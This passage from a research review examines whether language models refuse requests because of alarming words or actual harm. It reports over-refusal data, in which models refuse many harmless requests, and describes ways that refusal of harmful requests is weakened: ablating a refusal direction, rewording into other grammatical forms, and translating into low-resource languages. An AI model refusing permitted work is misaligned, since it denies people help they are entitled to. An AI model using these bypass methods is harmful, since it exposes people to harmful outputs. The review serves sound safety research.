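The direction also reflects how a prompt uses a word. In XSTest, many safe and unsafe prompts contain the word "kill", and it is the most influential word in both groups. Yet a randomly chosen unsafe prompt was further towards refusal along this direction than a randomly chosen safe one between 94 and 99.8 per cent of the time, depending on the model. By the time a model is about to answer, then, the signal that alarming words increase already contains a good deal of information about whether the request is harmful.

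### Harmless requests with the same alarming words

Testing the wording view's other prediction requires contrast pairs, which remove the harm from a request but keep its wording. *DeShortcut-Align* (September 2026) includes such a test on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with standard reinforcement learning for safety.

The researchers took 150 harmful prompts and identified the words in each that most affected whether the model refused. They then had GPT-4o write a harmless request around the same words, for example one about education or about defending a computer system. The model refused 148 of the 150 harmful prompts and 142 of the 150 harmless ones.

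The model still answered other questions, solving about 92 per cent of a set of difficult mathematics problems. The refusals came from safety training, which raised the model's average refusal rate on three tests of over-refusal from 1.7 per cent to 74.3 per cent. The model could have learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with alarming words, since a version trained partly on such harmless requests refused far fewer of them.

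However, the 94.67 per cent includes answers that helped but added an unnecessary safety warning, so the share of outright refusals may be lower.

A more serious problem is that the pairs share a topic as well as words. Each harmless request kept up to 15 words or word fragments from the harmful one, which is hard to do without also keeping the topic. A question about stopping an attack has the same topic as a question about carrying it out. The test shows that the user's intent had almost no effect on the model, but it doesn't show whether the model was responding to the vocabulary or the topic.

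This model was also an extreme case, refusing or hedging on 70 per cent of a sample of XSTest's safe prompts, far more than any of the current models Jordan tested. The result shows what standard safety training can do to a small model, but it does not describe the assistants most people use.

### The harmless parts of harmful requests

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give a different account of over-refusal, in which topic plays a larger role. They note that most of a harmful request is harmless. In a request for help making a video of fake customer testimonials, for example, asking for help and making a video are both harmless. Safety training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model may learn to associate the harmless parts with refusal too. The researchers call these parts refusal triggers.

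To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harm from the requests in a safety training set and leave everything else unchanged. They kept only the rewritten requests that GPT-4o was willing to answer. They then trained Llama 2 and a version of Llama 3 that its makers had modified to refuse very little. The training data paired the original harmful requests with refusals and also included ordinary harmless examples. After training, both models refused most of the harmless rewritten requests.

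The researchers also rewrote the leftovers in several versions, each less like the originals than the one before. The table gives the percentage of each version that the models refused.

| Version of the harmless leftover | Llama 3 before training | Llama 3 after | Llama 2 before training | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As extracted | 3.6 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 66.9 |
| Same content in different words | 3.2 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.1 |
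| One element dropped or slightly changed | 3.2 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 |

Changing the words but keeping the content lowered the refusal rate by less than one point in both models, while dropping content lowered it by 26 points in Llama 3 and 35 in Llama 2. This counts against the strict wording view, because a model that relied on the exact words should have refused the reworded version less often. These models seem to have responded to the things and actions that a request mentions. If so, refusal still depended on how closely a request's subject matter resembled the training data, rather than on harm.

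This result conflicts with the synonym test less than it first appears to. The leftovers no longer contained openly harmful words, so rewording them was like swapping the uninfluential words in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which also made almost no difference. Together, the two studies suggest that a few alarming words have an effect of their own, while ordinary words matter mainly for the content they convey.

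The training in the trigger study made some refusal indiscriminate, so its high refusal rates are harder to interpret. In one of its main comparisons, the Llama 3 model trained on harmful requests and ordinary examples refused 96 per cent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, which have almost nothing in common with harmful requests. The decline in refusal rates down the table is therefore better evidence that refusal follows wording than the high rates at the top.

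Xue and colleagues also compared activations in a Llama 2 model trained on harmful requests alone. Among everyday harmless requests, the ones it refused had activations more similar to those of the triggers than the ones it answered did. This fits their account, but it is only a correlation. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) provides causal evidence that training can tie refusal to a particular word. Kim and Kim added a stock refusal sentence only to the training answers for requests containing a chosen word, and the model then answered fewer harmless requests containing that word.

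### Harmful requests and larger models

Most of this evidence concerns harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. For harmful requests, the effect of wording is smaller and harder to isolate. When Zhang and colleagues made similar one-word swaps in OR-Bench's toxic prompts, refusal fell by 8 to 23 points, but by only 1 to 10 points among the pairs that both judges accepted as the same request. A quarter of the prompts had no harmless synonym because the word named the harm itself, so changing it would have changed the request.

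Although the models refused less often, the share of answers that a guard model labelled harmful rose by at most 4 percentage points. The refusal count includes only explicit refusals, so a safe answer that doesn't state a refusal counts as a non-refusal. Such answers probably account for many of the lost refusals. The researchers conclude that current safety behaviour rests partly on surface wording. That is fair, but the part looks modest for harmful requests to these models.

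The selection of the harmful prompts is another reason for caution. The 1,353 prompts in the insertion test passed through a filter that favoured prompts a simple word-counting classifier could not tell from harmless ones. Qwen3.5-4B still refused 1,032 of them more than 80 per cent of the time. If the model answers most of the similar harmless prompts, it must be using something other than individual words, but if it refuses those too, the wording view gains support.

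The eight models are also small by current standards, and all the prompts were in English. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the problem persisted in the larger models. An alarming word at the end of a prompt raised refusal by 10 points in the smallest model, 37 or 38 in the next two, 46 in the 9-billion-parameter model and 49 in the largest.

The leading commercial models refuse far fewer harmless prompts, so there are fewer refusals that wording could explain. Qwen3.5-4B refused 89 per cent of the hard OR-Bench prompts. On the same benchmark, Jordan found that Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2 per cent, and the provider's classifier blocked another 17.4 per cent before the model could answer. Researchers could also run the insertion and replacement tests on commercial models, because the tests require only a model's answers, but they would have to count the classifier's blocks separately.

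In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) made five paraphrases of each of 2,000 prompts from over-refusal tests. Every model they tested, including OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o mini, sometimes refused one prompt while accepting others close to it in meaning. But GPT-4o mini refused only 3.8 per cent of the prompts, compared with 62 per cent for the older Llama 2 13B. The automatic check that paraphrases kept the original meaning was also loose, so some of these inconsistencies may be reasonable responses to different requests.

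## The view that refusal mainly follows harm

Experiments on single words show that vocabulary affects refusal, but not that reacting to vocabulary is a mistake. A pharmacist may question a customer who mentions wanting to hide a purchase, and this is a response to risk even though the customer's words prompted it. On the harm view, language models refuse in much the same way. Refusal depends on what an answer would make possible and how likely the user is to misuse it, and wording matters mainly because it helps indicate one or the other.

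### Words as evidence of intent

An invented example shows how much a few words can reasonably matter. Suppose that 2 per cent of the requests an assistant receives are harmful, and that a phrase about avoiding detection occurs in 20 per cent of harmful requests and 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, the numbers would be:

| | With the phrase | Without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
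| Harmful requests | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Harmless requests | 49 | 9,751 | 9,800 |
| All requests | 89 | 9,911 | 10,000 |

Of the 89 requests with the phrase, 40 are harmful, or about 45 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer directly:

probability of harm given the phrase = (0.02 × 0.20) ÷ (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.005) ≈ 0.45

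The phrase is 40 times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. This likelihood ratio determines how much the phrase should raise the estimated probability of harm. Most harmful requests don't contain the phrase, so its absence lowers the probability only from 2 to 1.6 per cent.

Whether a 45 per cent chance of harm justifies a refusal depends on how much worse it is to help with a harmful request than to refuse a harmless one. If it is ten times as bad, the model should refuse whenever the probability of harm is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. The phrase then raises the probability from well below this threshold to well above it. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, and the model should answer even when the phrase is present. The same phrase can therefore justify refusing a request for dangerous information but not a request for something mild.

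Stylized-ImageNet repaints each photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture gives no evidence of what the object is. In ordinary photographs texture is good evidence, but a clear outline is usually enough to identify the object without it. The content of a request, however, often leaves the user's purpose unclear, so the wording can add information.

How much information a word adds depends on the rest of the request. "Kill" is probably more common in harmful requests than in harmless ones overall, but among requests that also mention a Python process, it is about equally common in both (a likelihood ratio close to 1). A word is an informative cue if it still helps to separate harmful from harmless requests given everything else in them. It is a misleading cue if the rest of the request makes it uninformative but the model still gives it its usual weight. Large effects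 from informative cues are compatible with the harm view, but large effects from misleading cues are evidence against it.

Some users also choose their words to get past a refusal. If a tenth of harmless requests mention research and only a hundredth of harmful ones do, mentioning research is evidence that a request is harmless. Once people with harmful aims learn this and mention research just as often, it is no longer evidence. A model trained on the earlier pattern would give the mention too much weight. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the company's reviewers found the model slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user presented this as an academic or historical exercise. Presenting a request this way is evidence of a harmless purpose, but it is very easy to fake.

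### When rewording changes the request

Repainting a photograph of a dog does not change what it shows, so the experimenter can keep the label without checking each image. Rewording a request, however, can change what it asks for. Someone who wants a review of a restaurant they visited is asking for ordinary writing help, but someone who wants twenty reviews, each from a different invented customer, is probably asking for help with fraud, even though the two requests share most of their words.

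A rewording can change what the answer would let someone do, or only the evidence about who is asking and why. If a model refuses one version and answers the other, it has clearly made a mistake only if the rewording changed neither. Someone has to judge this for each pair of requests, and judges can disagree, as they did over Zhang and colleagues' synonyms.

The automatic graders that score a model's answers can also be wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 in a test on hateful content, and OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate offensive text. OpenAI's policies allow such translations, but the test had counted them as failures.

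### Varying harm and grading it

If refusal mainly follows harm, then harm should make a larger difference than alarming words when researchers vary the two separately. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, ran a pre-registered test of this on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model refused 100 per cent of harmful requests, with or without alarming words. It refused 59 per cent of harmless requests with alarming words and 8 per cent of those without them, although the two harmless groups came from different collections.

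Another approach is to grade requests by harm and see whether refusal rises with the grade. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, including fraud, privacy and hate speech. Each topic had requests at five levels, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and each request had two paraphrases. Gondil tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

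Refusal rose from 0.3 per cent for borderline requests to 57 per cent for likely harmful ones, the next level up, though Gondil does not specify which model these figures are for. Every level covered the same ten topics in equal proportions, so a model that refused by topic alone would not have produced this jump. But the design did not hold vocabulary constant. More harmful requests probably sounded more harmful too, and those at the top level came from AdvBench, a widely used collection of openly harmful requests. The result therefore does not separate harm from wording.

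The paraphrases provide some evidence about wording. The two Claude models behaved consistently across the versions of a request for 87 to 89 per cent of requests, compared with 75 per cent for GPT-5.2, which gave mixed results on 75 of the 300 requests. Jordan found that models sometimes change their answer when they receive exactly the same prompt again, so some of this variation is probably chance and the figures probably overstate the effect of paraphrasing.

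Gondil also observes that models refused almost no requests between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, and concludes that they switch quickly from nearly always answering to nearly always refusing. However, each request had three versions with one answer to each, so the only possible refusal rates were 0, 33, 67 and 100 per cent, which accounts for most of the gap.

The study mainly tested whether models can predict their own refusals. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the request again in a new conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.1 405B 80 per cent. Gondil suggests that safety training creates representations of harm that a model can partly access. That fits the harm view, but a model that refused because of particular words could also predict its refusals well, since the same words appear both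 times.

### One scenario in 200 wordings

If refusal followed harm alone, a model would respond the same way to every rewording of a request. Claude Sonnet 4 did so when researchers rewrote a published scenario in which a model is under pressure to trade on inside information. They wrote 200 versions meant to keep the same meaning, in four length groups ranging from much shorter than the original to much longer. They ran each version 100 times, and Claude Sonnet 4 did not assist with the trade in any of the 20,000 runs.

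Other models were less consistent. Llama 2 complied more often as the prompt got closer to the original's length, and its harmful compliance rate stayed high when the prompt was much longer than the original. A Llama 3 model complied in more than 85 per cent of runs with the exact published wording, but in about 1 per cent with shorter versions.

A much shorter version of the scenario may leave out some of the pressure on the model, so length is not purely a surface cue here. That could explain part of the pattern in Llama 2. It less convincingly explains the Llama 3 model's high rate, which was tied to one particular prompt. That model's training data may have included the published scenario, but the experiment did not test this. All of these results also come from a single scenario, which may be an easy one for Claude Sonnet 4.

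### Error rates in leading models

Most of the experiments that support the wording view used small open-weight models. The companies that build the leading models publish those models' error rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. Anthropic tests its models on single messages in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. The harmful and harmless requests cover the same 16 policy areas. The table shows the rates of two errors, harmful compliance and refusal of harmless requests. It gives each rate first without a system prompt and then with the safety instructions and other text in the system prompt for claude.ai, the company's chat site. Harmful compliance here means any answer that gave some help with the harm.

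| Model | Harmful compliance, no system prompt (%) | Harmful compliance, claude.ai (%) | Over-refusal, no system prompt (%) | Over-refusal, claude.ai (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66 | 1.46 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

A model that refused whenever a sensitive topic came up would refuse most of the harmless requests, but these models refuse almost none of them. This is strong evidence against refusal by topic. It is weaker evidence against refusal by vocabulary, because the harmful and harmless requests cover the same subjects but may use different words.

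Without a system prompt, most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on harmful requests came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to decline the explicit request, then add practical details meant to reduce harm. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted many of these answers as harmful even though they discouraged drug use. In such cases the model had identified the harmful request but misjudged which related details were safe to give, which looks more like an error about harm than a reaction to a word.

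OpenAI's newest models show a similar pattern. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refuses fewer harmless ones. Making a model more or less cautious would normally reduce one error and increase the other, as it seems to have done in most of the models Cui and colleagues tested in 2024. To reduce both, a model has to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, although it could do this by using surface cues more skilfully.

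Some of OpenAI's tests use conversations about self-harm or violence that can reveal a harmful intention as a whole, though typically no single message does. OpenAI reports significant gains for Astra on all of these tests. A rule that looked for alarming words in one message would miss many such cases, so these gains support the harm view more directly than a low error rate on single requests does.

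A change in training may have contributed to this progress. Starting with GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models to give safe answers, whereas earlier models had been trained to decide whether to answer a request at all. Compared with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, GPT-5's reasoning model was safer and considerably more helpful. Safety improved most on dual-use prompts, which ask for knowledge with both harmless and harmful applications. When the training signal depends on the content of the answer, an alarming word in the request should be less useful for predicting that signal. But these comparisons measured safety and helpfulness in general, so they support this explanation only indirectly.

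The two errors still trade off in cybersecurity, where an attacker and a defender may need the same code. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison but refused malicious requests least often, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Better handling of vocabulary would not solve this problem, because whether a request is legitimate often depends on who is asking and whether they have permission.

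The rates in the table are also for the models alone, without the separate classifiers that Anthropic runs in its products. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said that the safeguards around Fable 5 would sometimes catch harmless requests and were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that two months later the company cut the biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms. Users can therefore get far more unnecessary refusals than the model alone produces.

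### Effects that extreme rates can hide

When a model refuses nearly all requests, wording can make little visible difference to the refusal rate. Suppose that refusal depends on an internal score through an S-shaped (logistic) curve, and that an alarming word always raises the score by the same amount. A word that raises refusal from 50 to 88 per cent would then raise it from 99 to only 99.9 per cent. Kwon's result for harmful requests is open to this objection because the model refused all of them in both groups. Refusing 100 out of 100 requests is also statistically compatible with a true refusal rate of 97 per cent, and a difference of three points would matter for a product with millions of users.

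Over-refusal rates near zero have the same weakness. Claude Opus 5 refused 0.09 per cent of the harmless requests in Anthropic's test, but 6.2 per cent of the prompts in the hard part of OR-Bench when Jordan tested it. Some of the OR-Bench prompts may be harmful, but a difference this large suggests that Anthropic's easier test misses many unnecessary refusals. Developers have responded with harder tests. Anthropic added more difficult sets of harmful and harmless requests when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and OpenAI now reports results on conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly.

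The other objection is that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59 per cent of harmless requests with alarming words, 51 percentage points more than for harmless requests without such words. The true effect of the words may be smaller, since requests from different collections can differ in other ways. Even so, treating words as evidence of harm cannot justify refusing most of a set of harmless requests, because an alarming word should hardly change the estimate of harm when the rest of the request makes its purpose plain. For this model at least, wording affected refusal more than its value as evidence justified.

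Defenders of the harm view can reply that this is a weakness of small models, since the current models that Jordan tested refused very few of XSTest's safe prompts. But XSTest has been public since 2023, and developers may have trained their models on similar prompts. The same models refused a larger share of the hard OR-Bench prompts. We cannot tell from error rates alone whether those refusals came from particular words or from a mistaken estimate of harm.

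## The view that models recognise harm but wording decides whether they refuse

The third view splits refusal into two steps. A model first recognises that a request is harmful, and then other factors, which may include the wording, determine whether it refuses. Refusal rates show only the combined result of both steps, so most of the evidence comes from measuring and altering activations inside open-weight models.

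### Separate signals for harm and refusal

This work began with a simple way of switching refusal on and off. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they compared the activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions:

refusal direction = average activation for harmful instructions − average activation for harmless instructions

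They calculated this at many layers and token positions and kept the version that controlled refusal best. Removing this direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Harmful and harmless instructions differ in harm, vocabulary and whether the model refuses them, so the subtraction doesn't show what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that it might stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. There may also be more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 sets of refusals, although steering along any of them had much the same effect.

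Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate harm from refusal by studying requests that models had wrongly answered or refused. They took activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with a few template tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. Harmful requests that the model had answered resembled refused harmful requests at the first position and answered harmless requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model had refused resembled answered harmless requests at the first position and refused harmful requests at the second. The activations therefore seemed to reflect harmfulness at the first position and whether the model would refuse at the second.

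Zhao and colleagues took the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the first position as a harm direction. According to their conference slides, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction in Llama 2 was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a test that would distinguish the two. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

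The result for the refusal direction is hard to interpret. A reader of the forum version, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The reply was that the direction may make the model produce words that express refusal. If so, the direction would favour "No" however the model judged the cake, and the unchanged answer would not show that the model's judgement was unchanged.

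The result for the harm direction is more informative, but it does not hold in every model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) reports in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* that the harm direction reversed 33 per cent of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23 per cent in an initial test, but none in a stricter test that used random directions of the same size as a control.

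Zhao and colleagues also built a detector from the harm signal and tested it on harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2. The detector caught 75 per cent of them, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model. The signal also changed little when the researchers retrained models to accept harmful requests. Models therefore answer at least some requests that their own activations mark as harmful.

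### The same requests in eight grammatical forms

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, tested whether changing only the grammar of a request can stop a model from refusing it even when the model recognises the harm. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 benign requests on related topics from a public test set, all worded as commands. A language model rewrote each one in seven other forms: a statement, a hypothetical, a noun phrase, a passive question, and questions in the present, past and future tenses. The researchers then gave the harmful requests to 16 models from eight families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each request ten times, and an answer counted as harmful compliance only if a guard model labelled it both compliant and harmful.

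The same form of wording produced the highest rate of harmful compliance within ten tries in all 16 models. The rate was higher in that form than for commands by between 15 percentage points (Tulu 3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B). Larger models were not reliably less affected, since the larger model had the bigger increase in three of the eight families.

Allowing ten tries makes the effect look larger than it is for a single answer. A model that answers a request one time in ten will answer it at least once in ten independent tries about 65 per cent of the time. In Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model that the researchers studied separately, the increase was 60 points with ten tries but 24 points when the model gave only its most likely answer. Grading errors probably didn't inflate the rates. The guard model agreed with human labels on 110 of 120 answers, and in nine of the ten disagreements it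 recorded a refusal where the human saw compliance.

The researchers then fitted a probe for harm on 70 per cent of the commands. They averaged the activations for harmful and benign commands separately, and labelled each new request by the average it more closely resembled. They tested the probe on the remaining requests in all eight forms. It was right about 70 per cent of the time in every form, including those in which the models often complied. Klerings and colleagues concluded that the models still recognised the harm and that something about the form interfered with refusal.

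### Strengthening and weakening a feature for commands

To find out what interfered, they examined Gemma-2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active for any given input. They searched the first five layers for features that would increase the refusal signal and were more active in commands than in hypotheticals, then kept those whose labels mentioned grammar or phrasing. The feature with the strongest effect was labelled as relating to imperative verbs and expressions related to commands.

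When Gemma-2 2B gave one response to each request, it answered 97 harmful requests across the seven other forms. It refused all 97 when the researchers strengthened the command feature. Three randomly chosen features, strengthened by the same factor, produced refusals in 18 per cent of cases on average. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse between 49 and 66 per cent of the benign requests it had answered, depending on the form.

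Weakening the feature had much less effect. The model had refused all 100 harmful commands. With the feature weakened, it answered 23 of them, but only 8 of those answers were harmful. In one of the harmless answers, the model was asked for a blog post in favour of killing a group of people and wrote about how much the world would lose without them.

Two larger models gave similar results with features labelled as being about instructions or guidance. The figures in the table are percentages, and the one for benign requests in Gemma is an average over the seven forms.

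| Model | Answered harmful requests refused after strengthening | Answered benign requests refused after strengthening | Refused harmful commands answered after weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 100 | 55.4 | 8.0 (harmful answers only) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.2 | 57.5 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 43.6 | 3.1 |

Klerings and colleagues infer that refusal depends on harm and form together, in what they call a soft AND gate. As an invented example, suppose that a model gives each request a harm score and a command score, and refuses when they add up to 10 or more. If commands normally have a command score of 4 and hypotheticals 1, the model would normally refuse a command with a harm score of at least 6, but a hypothetical only if its harm score is at least 9.

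- A request with a harm score of 12 gets a refusal in any form.
- A request with a harm score of 7 gets a refusal as a command (11) but an answer as a hypothetical (8).
- A benign request on a sensitive topic, with a harm score of 4, normally gets an answer. If someone strengthens the command score to 6, it gets a refusal.
- An everyday request with a harm score of 0 gets an answer even then.

The first case explains why weakening the command feature rarely produced harmful answers, and the third explains why strengthening it affected only some of the benign requests. A further test supports the last case. Klerings and colleagues found that three models refused at most 1 per cent of 60 everyday commands, but 90 to 99 per cent of the harmful commands and 10 to 35 per cent of the benign commands on related topics.

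Klerings and colleagues go further in their conclusion and suggest that syntax is a necessary condition for refusal. Their figures don't support this, because Gemma-2 2B still refused 76 of the 100 harmful requests in the form that drew the fewest refusals, and 98 of the 100 worded as statements. For this model, form mattered mainly for requests near the boundary between refusing and answering.

The random features are also a weaker control than they seem. The researchers chose the command feature partly because strengthening it would increase the refusal signal, but they did not choose the random features for this reason. A fairer control would use features that increase the signal just as much but are unrelated to grammar. If those also produced refusals every time, the experiment would show that the model can be pushed into refusing from an early layer, but not that commands have a special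 role. The researchers also reported no random control for the benign requests.

### Is being a command really a surface cue?

Another language model wrote the feature's label by summarising the texts in which the feature was active. Klerings and colleagues say such labels are only rough, and their other results give reason to doubt this one. Gemma-2 2B refused harmful statements almost as often as harmful commands, and it refused slightly more benign statements (30 of 100) than benign commands (25). Several other features that increased refusal had labels about "how to" phrases or requests for information. The feature might therefore respond to a user openly asking for help with a task, rather than to the grammar of a command.

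The wording of a request may partly reflect what the user is asking for. Someone who tells a model to produce instructions clearly wants instructions, while someone who asks about the past may want history. A model that refuses the first request more readily is using this evidence about what the user wants, as we would expect if models refuse because of harm. Klerings and colleagues intended the rewritten requests to keep the same meaning, but the manual checks they describe mainly covered grammar.

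This objection does not excuse the measured compliance, because an answer counted as compliance only if the guard model judged it harmful. A model that took a question to be about history could have given a harmless historical answer, but in these cases it didn't. The objection is stronger against the claim that the internal feature represents only grammar.

### What a harm probe detects

The claim that models recognise harm in every form rests on a probe with about 70 per cent accuracy, when guessing would be right half the time. The task was hard because the benign requests were deliberately similar to the harmful ones. But in the worst form, Gemma-2 2B answered 24 of the 100 harmful requests, and those could be the ones whose harm it failed to recognise. The probe's average accuracy over all requests would not reveal this. Zhao and colleagues' comparison is better on this point because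 they separately examined harmful requests that the models had answered.

A probe can also succeed by detecting words. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained harm probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes were over 98 per cent accurate on new examples from the training datasets, but a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did almost as well. On two other collections of harmful requests, the probes identified between 0 and 43 per cent of the requests.

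The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure. The probes correctly labelled only 8 to 37 per cent of these requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the structure, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. The probes had evidently learned to treat certain ways of phrasing an instruction as signs of harm. They also labelled 40 to 80 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts as harmful.

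Klerings and colleagues' probe is less open to the criticism about phrasing, because it worked equally well in eight grammatical forms and the benign requests were commands too. The activations therefore hold some information that survives a change of grammar, but that information could be vocabulary. Rewriting a command as a question leaves most of its nouns and verbs in place, so a probe that detected alarming words would be just as stable across the eight forms. Running a word-counting classifier on the same requests would show how much of the 70 per cent can be explained by vocabulary alone.

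Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Texture-biased image networks, for example, made little use of the shape information in their activations. The evidence that the information was present was stronger for those networks, because the shape probes beat guessing by a much wider margin than the harm probes did.

Reblitz-Richardson tested directly which information refusal uses by copying parts of a model's activations from one request into a closely matched request that called for the opposite moral judgement. The test measured how far the model's moral judgement and refusal signal moved. In OLMo-3 7B, copying more of the moral information moved the judgement further, up to 66 per cent of the full effect, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Refusal in this model seems to depend on a narrow harm signal and to be unaffected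 by much of what the model represents about right and wrong.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of copying moved refusal by 85 per cent of the full effect and judgement by 79 per cent, which suggests that much less of the moral information went unused than in OLMo. The OLMo result is also tentative, because it comes from 42 pairs of requests, the estimated difference between judgement and refusal is statistically compatible with zero, and the model refused only about 17 per cent of even the most severe requests in one of the tests. The amount of information about harm that a model contains but does not use when refusing probably varies between model families.

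### The language of the request

Translating a request changes every word but is meant to keep the content, so it offers another test of the third view. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and the major Indian languages. They calculated a harm direction for each of six languages (English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam) from harmful requests and matched benign ones. In the middle of the network, the English direction had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to the others. The activation change that accompanied a refusal occurred mostly in late layers and was nearly unrelated to the harm direction.

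Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised parts, called experts. The experts most associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers, but hardly at all in the last layer. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detects harm in a way shared across languages but turns that detection into a refusal separately for each one, so uneven refusal across languages is not a failure to detect harm.

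The researchers' measurements also fit a weaker conclusion, that the model may detect harm in the Indian languages but less clearly than in English. The harm signal was about one and a half times as strong in English, and a probe for harm was about 7 points more accurate. When the researchers strengthened the harm direction as the model wrote its answer, the model refused 65 per cent of the harmful requests that it had previously answered in Indian languages, compared with 4 per cent of benign requests. This shows that the harm signal influences refusal, but it also suggests that the signal had been too weak in those cases.

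Kompella and Mahajan also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 7 per cent of harmful requests in English and an average of 28 per cent in the Indian languages. The gap can be much larger for languages with very little training text. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful requests into 13 languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9 per cent in English, 29.2 per cent in Korean and 82.9 per cent in Yoruba. A refusal direction calculated from English also controlled refusal in the other languages, which fits the idea of a shared mechanism. But harmful and harmless requests were often less clearly separated in the model's activations outside English, and Wang and colleagues blame the extra compliance on this.

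Ivanova's *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik using Qwen2.5-14B. The separation score in the table is 1 when harmful and harmless requests form two perfectly distinct groups, and close to 0 when the groups overlap.

| Language | Harmful requests not refused (%) | Separation of harmful from harmless |
|---|---|---|
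| English | 4.9 | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 0.065 |

The model refuses least often in the languages where it is worst at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. This counts against the view for Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik, where the model may not recognise the harm. The view fits better where a model handles the language well, as Sarvam-30B presumably does with Hindi.

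A model may neither refuse a harmful request nor help with it, especially in a language it can barely write. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four open models 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. Refusal rates were 40 to 93 percentage points lower in Somali. The largest gap was in Llama 3.1 8B, which refused all 100 requests in English and 7 in Somali. But only 12 of its Somali answers engaged with the harmful request, while 81 were incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. On 50 harmless Somali requests, it gave a helpful answer 2 per cent of the time. Counting every answer other than a refusal as compliance, as Ivanova does, probably overstates the harm in the languages models write worst.

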